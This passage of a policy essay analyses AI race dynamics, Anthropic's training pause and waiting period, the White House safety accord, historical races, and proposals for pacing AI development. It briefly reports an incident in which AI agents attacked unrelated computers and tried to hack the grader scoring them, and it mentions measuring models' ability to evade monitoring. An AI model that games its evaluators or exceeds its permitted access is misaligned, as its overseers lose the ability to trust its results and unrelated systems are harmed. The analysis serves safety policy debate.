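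In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices force others to follow. His best example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, skilled researchers are acting like the informed buyers that made adoption pressure work for vaccines, because they know what they are choosing and can easily go elsewhere. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but points out that applicants may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so speeds up both races.

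*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei expects Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but said this was probably a slight underestimate.

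Both can be right, because they measure different things. Customers may have to wait about six weeks longer for a better model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods with help from existing models, and use those methods when pretraining begins. The delay therefore sets the company back more in the market than in the race to automate AI research. It shows that Anthropic will give up some sales for safety, but is weak evidence that it would risk coming second to a milestone.

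The 14-day wait bears more directly on that race and seems to gain more time. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would come 37 days later. They used the same underlying model as Lifland, so the two estimates aren't independent. The effect is modest because researchers would spend the 14 days working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

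In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous level. A 14-day delay for each would total 12 weeks. That is a long delay for a company with a three-month lead, but it gives very little time to a field that does not yet know how to control superintelligence.

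The delay is also hard to verify. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. The embedded evaluators could settle this if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a weekend of unconfirmed rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking codes, which may explain some of the rise. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had begun trading on the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. In September, Karpf had remarked that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay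 going public". Anthropic reached that milestone on time and announced the delay 11 days later, when it had the money and a slower release could no longer hurt the share sale.

### Pressure from outside

Critics had been pressing Anthropic for months. According to Nolan, more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, among them Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. Amodei describes the delay as the company's own initiative, but it may have been both that and a response to the pressure.

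The White House has also asked for safety work, but not for delay. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

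The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the ones the companies have now accepted:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
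| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

The accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company can meet the first two deadlines by hiring people, without testing any model for longer. The accord will probably raise the number of safety staff, which is the easiest measure to improve and the one that slows a company least in a race. In Gan's model, companies responded to a higher safety share by also doing more capability research, so adding safety staff may achieve little by itself.

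Fear of misuse has led companies to make bigger sacrifices, such as OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. People can download Moonshot's models and strip out any filters, so leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections open to the company. Moonshot made this change while competing hard with American and Chinese companies.

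Lawsuits have also had an effect. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that it had moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and had squeezed months of planned testing into a week. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, but it announced parental controls within days of the suit and introduced them the next month. These protections came more than a year after the launch, and they address a harm that a family could see and sue over, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

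### Milestones or the market?

The main cuts since 2023 look like this:

| Company and date | What it cut | What competitors were doing | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, early 2023 | Time for reviews of AI products | OpenAI had launched ChatGPT | Market |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Computing power promised to Superalignment | Also launching chatbots | Mostly market |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Tests of GPT-4o, to one week | Google was about to hold its conference | Market, with a fixed date |
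| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests of o3, to days for some testers | Meta, Google and xAI were releasing models | Market |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to pause | Anthropic expected them to train without strong protections | Both |

Market pressure explains more of these cuts than milestone pressure does. In the first four, a company was trying to release a product or keep up with a competitor's, and there is no sign that anyone shortened a test to reach AGI sooner. Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for the danger of a race to the bottom. This evidence supports the rival hypothesis that any reward for speed will reduce care, and it counts against the idea that racing for adoption leaves safety work intact.

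However, a company racing for customers also sets itself a series of small milestones in the form of launch dates, and each one can rush testing, as a deadline rushed the FDA's reviewers. GPT-4o's testers were short of time because their leaders had picked a launch date, and Boeing's countdown clock is an example of the same pressure in an older industry.

The milestone race matters more in the last row. Anthropic's promise to pause would have applied most strongly to models that could automate AI research, where it would most fear falling behind. A company that loses a few weeks of chatbot sales can win the customers back, but if it expects the first automated researcher to put someone permanently ahead, a promise to stop just short of that point becomes almost impossible to keep. We should therefore expect market pressure to shorten tests and milestone pressure to weaken promises to delay,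 and the few known cases fit this.

The evidence is also skewed toward the market because outsiders mostly learn about decisions to release a product. If a company skipped some tests to start using a new model for its own research sooner, outsiders would see no launch date or customer complaints, and there might be no leak. Very few of the safety steps that companies have announced apply to this kind of internal use. Two examples are Anthropic's 14-day wait and its decision to limit its own staff's use of a model until it had tested it further.

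## Ways to make a finish line reward safety

How much a company gains by hurrying depends on what counts as winning and who gets the prize, and people can change both. They could refuse to count a milestone reached unsafely, share the prize, require an inspection when a company reaches the milestone, or stop competing to reach it.

### Counting only a safe arrival

Kennedy's goal for Apollo was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth. The Ansari X Prize rules applied the same idea. The prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft built for three people to a height of 100 kilometers, then do it again in the same craft within two weeks, so a team couldn't win with a flight that wrecked the craft. SpaceShipOne won the prize on 4 October 2004.

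Two flights are still a weak test, since a craft that crashes one time in ten would pass it 81% of the time. SpaceShipOne rolled 29 times on the way up in the first of its two flights, and the flight counted anyway. Its successor, SpaceShipTwo, broke up during a test in 2014 and killed the copilot.

A title for "safe AGI" would be harder to judge than SpaceShipOne's flight, where judges could see that the pilot had survived. Judges would need to know how an AI system will behave for years in situations nobody has tried. AI can also interfere with its own tests. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that was evaluating their performance. Lifland thinks that, with today's methods of assessing risk, people will inevitably disagree about which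 models are too dangerous to use.

Judges could settle for something they can check, such as a year of wide use without a serious accident. This would reward care against common failures, but it wouldn't help if the first serious accident were a catastrophe. The prize also differs from Apollo's, which was mostly prestige that onlookers could have withheld if the crew had died. A company that builds an automated AI researcher has the researcher even if it gets no recognition.

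### Sharing the win

The announcement of the human genome is the best-known shared finish in science. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. The public project had meant to finish each stretch of DNA to a high standard, but it responded by hurrying to produce a rough draft of nearly the whole genome and leaving the gaps for later.

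The two sides discussed working together in late 1999, but the talks failed, mainly over how long Celera could keep exclusive commercial rights to the combined data. President Clinton reportedly asked his science adviser to make peace. In May 2000 Ari Patrinos, who ran the Energy Department's part of the public project, invited Venter and the project's leader, Francis Collins, to his house for pizza and beer. After several meetings they agreed to announce their drafts together and to publish at the same time, though they did not agree to merge their data.

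Collins and Venter appeared with Clinton at the White House on 26 June 2000. John Sulston, who led the British part of the project, later wrote that the organizers had picked that date because Clinton and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, were both free. By then, the public project had assembled about 85% of the genome but brought only about a quarter to its final standard. The teams published in different journals in February 2001, after another quarrel over access to Celera's data. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, but scientists did not fill in the last 8% or so until 2022.

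The truce let both teams claim first place, but only after the race had changed how they worked. People could also easily forgive an unfinished genome, because the gaps hurt nobody and the scientists could return to them. The genome race had only two contenders, both of whom wanted to appear with the president, whereas AI has several leading companies, some of them in China.

A government could instead pay whoever comes second. In the short race in Han and colleagues' game, if the winner gets 60% of the final prize and the runner-up gets 40%, cutting corners against a safe competitor stops being worthwhile once the risk of disaster passes 0.45, compared with 0.67 when the winner takes everything. With a careless competitor, the threshold falls much further, from 0.99 to 0.21, because the second prize helps mostly by reducing how much a developer loses by coming second.

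In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modeled a race in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. They found that only the strongest teams enter if the winner takes all. An extra prize for a lesser result makes it more likely that somebody builds AGI, so they concluded that it would make public control more urgent. They recommended taxing AI and using government contracts to encourage cooperation. An extra prize can therefore make each team more careful but also speed up the race.

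Sharing the profits requires no sponsor. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that amount to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. The promise costs little to make, since such profits seem unlikely, but a company that came close to earning them would have a very strong reason to get out of it. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit, and in 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. A pledge also shares only money, so competitors who mainly fear that the winner will become too powerful will still hurry.

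### Turning the milestone into a checkpoint

Biologists have raced under a system of checkpoints before. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that moved DNA between species. Two years later the US government issued rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. Several teams were then racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team had to take its work with human DNA to a British military laboratory that was secure enough. Genentech built the gene chemically, a method that faced lighter restrictions because the scientists knew exactly what they were inserting, and won the race in 1978. The rules steered the race toward a method that their writers considered safer.

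Amodei wants something similar for AI. His September 2026 essay set out a plan with three steps:

- Every leading company would take in embedded evaluators.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He thought that even one or two extra years, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In November Amodei outlined a law to support the plan. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. The law would therefore cover the stage of development that outsiders see least.

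The law would also include what he calls a speed limit, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes at length, sees AI's help with AI research as a spectrum, from writing code for filtering data to building its own successor unaided. The spectrum has no obvious place to draw a line, so he suggests a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a small trial of the idea.

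Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

The delay's effect on the race could matter more than the delay itself. Anthropic's trial applies to models that advance the frontier. Suppose a law used the same wording and measured the frontier across the whole industry, and one company was three months ahead. The leader finishes a model in January but can't use it for research until April. By then its competitor has an equally good model, which no longer advances the frontier, so the competitor can use it immediately. The leader has lost its head start in research and would have gained little by skipping tests to finish in January. But if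 the law made the competitor wait too, the leader would stay three months ahead.

### What a checkpoint would measure

A rule like this needs a way to compare models' capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested using perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

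Anthropic's chief science officer answered in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
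- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

If Kaplan is right about the last point, a limit on loss would push the race toward the more dangerous method, the opposite of what the 1976 rules did for insulin. He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the danger the waiting period is meant to prevent, but it is also the hardest to measure, as METR found when it criticized Anthropic's staff survey.

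In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how easy it could be to cheat such a limit. A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would have to read a company's training data and algorithms to catch subtler ones. Honest companies would also keep discovering better methods that they weren't allowed to use. If the limit ended or somebody broke it, companies could use all these methods at once, and a new race could begin. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm, especially if it also covered research into better methods.

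Limiting the resources companies put into research may be easier than limiting the results. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log how it uses all its computing power and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, pacing cuts this share from 66% to 20%, and 51% of computing power goes to serving customers. They admit that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. A cap on the share would work much like the common rule in Gan's model.

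Somebody would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities research but exempt some safety work and service to customers, so that a company could slow down without giving up its income.

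### Objections to a checkpoint

Some people suspect that Amodei's proposals mainly serve Anthropic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside the company. When Anthropic earlier called for a way to slow AI down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. A draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in the fall of 2026 is better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's November essay takes the opposite position, saying in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

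Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, so the suspicion about that part of the plan is reasonable. It is less convincing for the waiting period, at least in the version that lets followers catch up, because that version would set back the leader most, and Anthropic is often the leader.

Getting every company to join is also difficult. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to slow AI down, and harder still to get all its competitors to agree on a method. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

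Companies would also have to prove that they had slowed down. Anthropic has named the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories for 13 years. A forbidden experiment in a data center is much harder to recognize than a missile, and giving outsiders access does not by itself solve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could say that it had left evidence out, but readers still have to trust its judgment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public regular figures on AI's share of its research, its oversight of AI agents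 and its use of computing power. These would help if outsiders could check them and other companies published the same.

The hardest objection concerns China. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He relies on export controls to keep China behind while American companies slow down. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as competition with China allowed.

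Both positions are consistent with a lead of several months. Without China's agreement, the United States could spend two of those months on Amodei's waiting period, but it could not wait for years. The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September 2026.

### Dropping the finish line

The United States has dropped out of a milestone race before. In June 1963, a day after Pan Am reserved several of the planned Anglo-French Concordes, Kennedy announced that the country would build its own supersonic airliner. Congress stopped funding it in 1971 because of its cost, noise and possible harm to the atmosphere. The Soviet Tu-144 had already won the race by flying two months before Concorde. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, and the type made only 55 passenger flights. Concorde worked well, but only two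 airlines bought it. The United States still kept most of the market, because Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747s.

Jeffrey Ding recommends a similar choice for AI. He wants governments to train many more ordinary engineers to use it, including at community colleges, and to help smaller companies adopt it. RAND's Brian Jackson also recommends resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from accidents and misuse. Unlike the other approaches, this one doesn't require a rival's consent. Better security, monitoring and emergency planning would be useful even if someone else built AGI first.

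Companies also cut corners on safety in races for adoption, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX and OpenAI seems to have done with its one-week test of GPT-4o. If a government only changed the goal from "be first to AGI" to "win 80% of the market", it would probably get the same hurried tests. To prevent that, it would also have to make companies report accidents, make it easy for customers to switch, and hold companies liable for harm to people who never chose the product.

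The comparison with Concorde may also fail, because a supersonic airliner could not design a better one, so Boeing lost nothing permanent by staying out. If an automated AI researcher would let its owner keep extending its lead, a country that ignored the milestone could lose the race for adoption as well. A government also can't make its companies ignore the milestone. OpenAI's leaders lost interest in the word AGI but then set a date for an automated researcher.

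The approaches differ in how many people have to agree and in what somebody has to be able to measure:

| Approach | Who must agree | What must be measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Count only a safe arrival | The investors, officials and journalists who decide what counts as winning | How AI will behave in situations nobody has tested |
| Share the win | Every company that might win, before any of them is sure of winning | Who finished, and how much they earned |
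| Turn the milestone into a checkpoint | Congress or all the leading companies, and China for a long delay | How capable a model is, and how companies use it internally |
| Compete on adoption and resilience | One government can start alone | Accidents and other harm, in time for buyers and courts to respond |

Sharing the winner's profits needs the least new science, because accountants can already measure profits, but companies have to commit to it before they know who will win. That is getting harder as they list on the stock market and take on shareholders who expect to keep the profits. A checkpoint needs measurements that are still crude, though a waiting period could start with a rough rule, such as making every new flagship model wait. A checkpoint is also the only one of these approaches that would directly restrain a company from using a new model on its own research before anyone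 outside had examined it.
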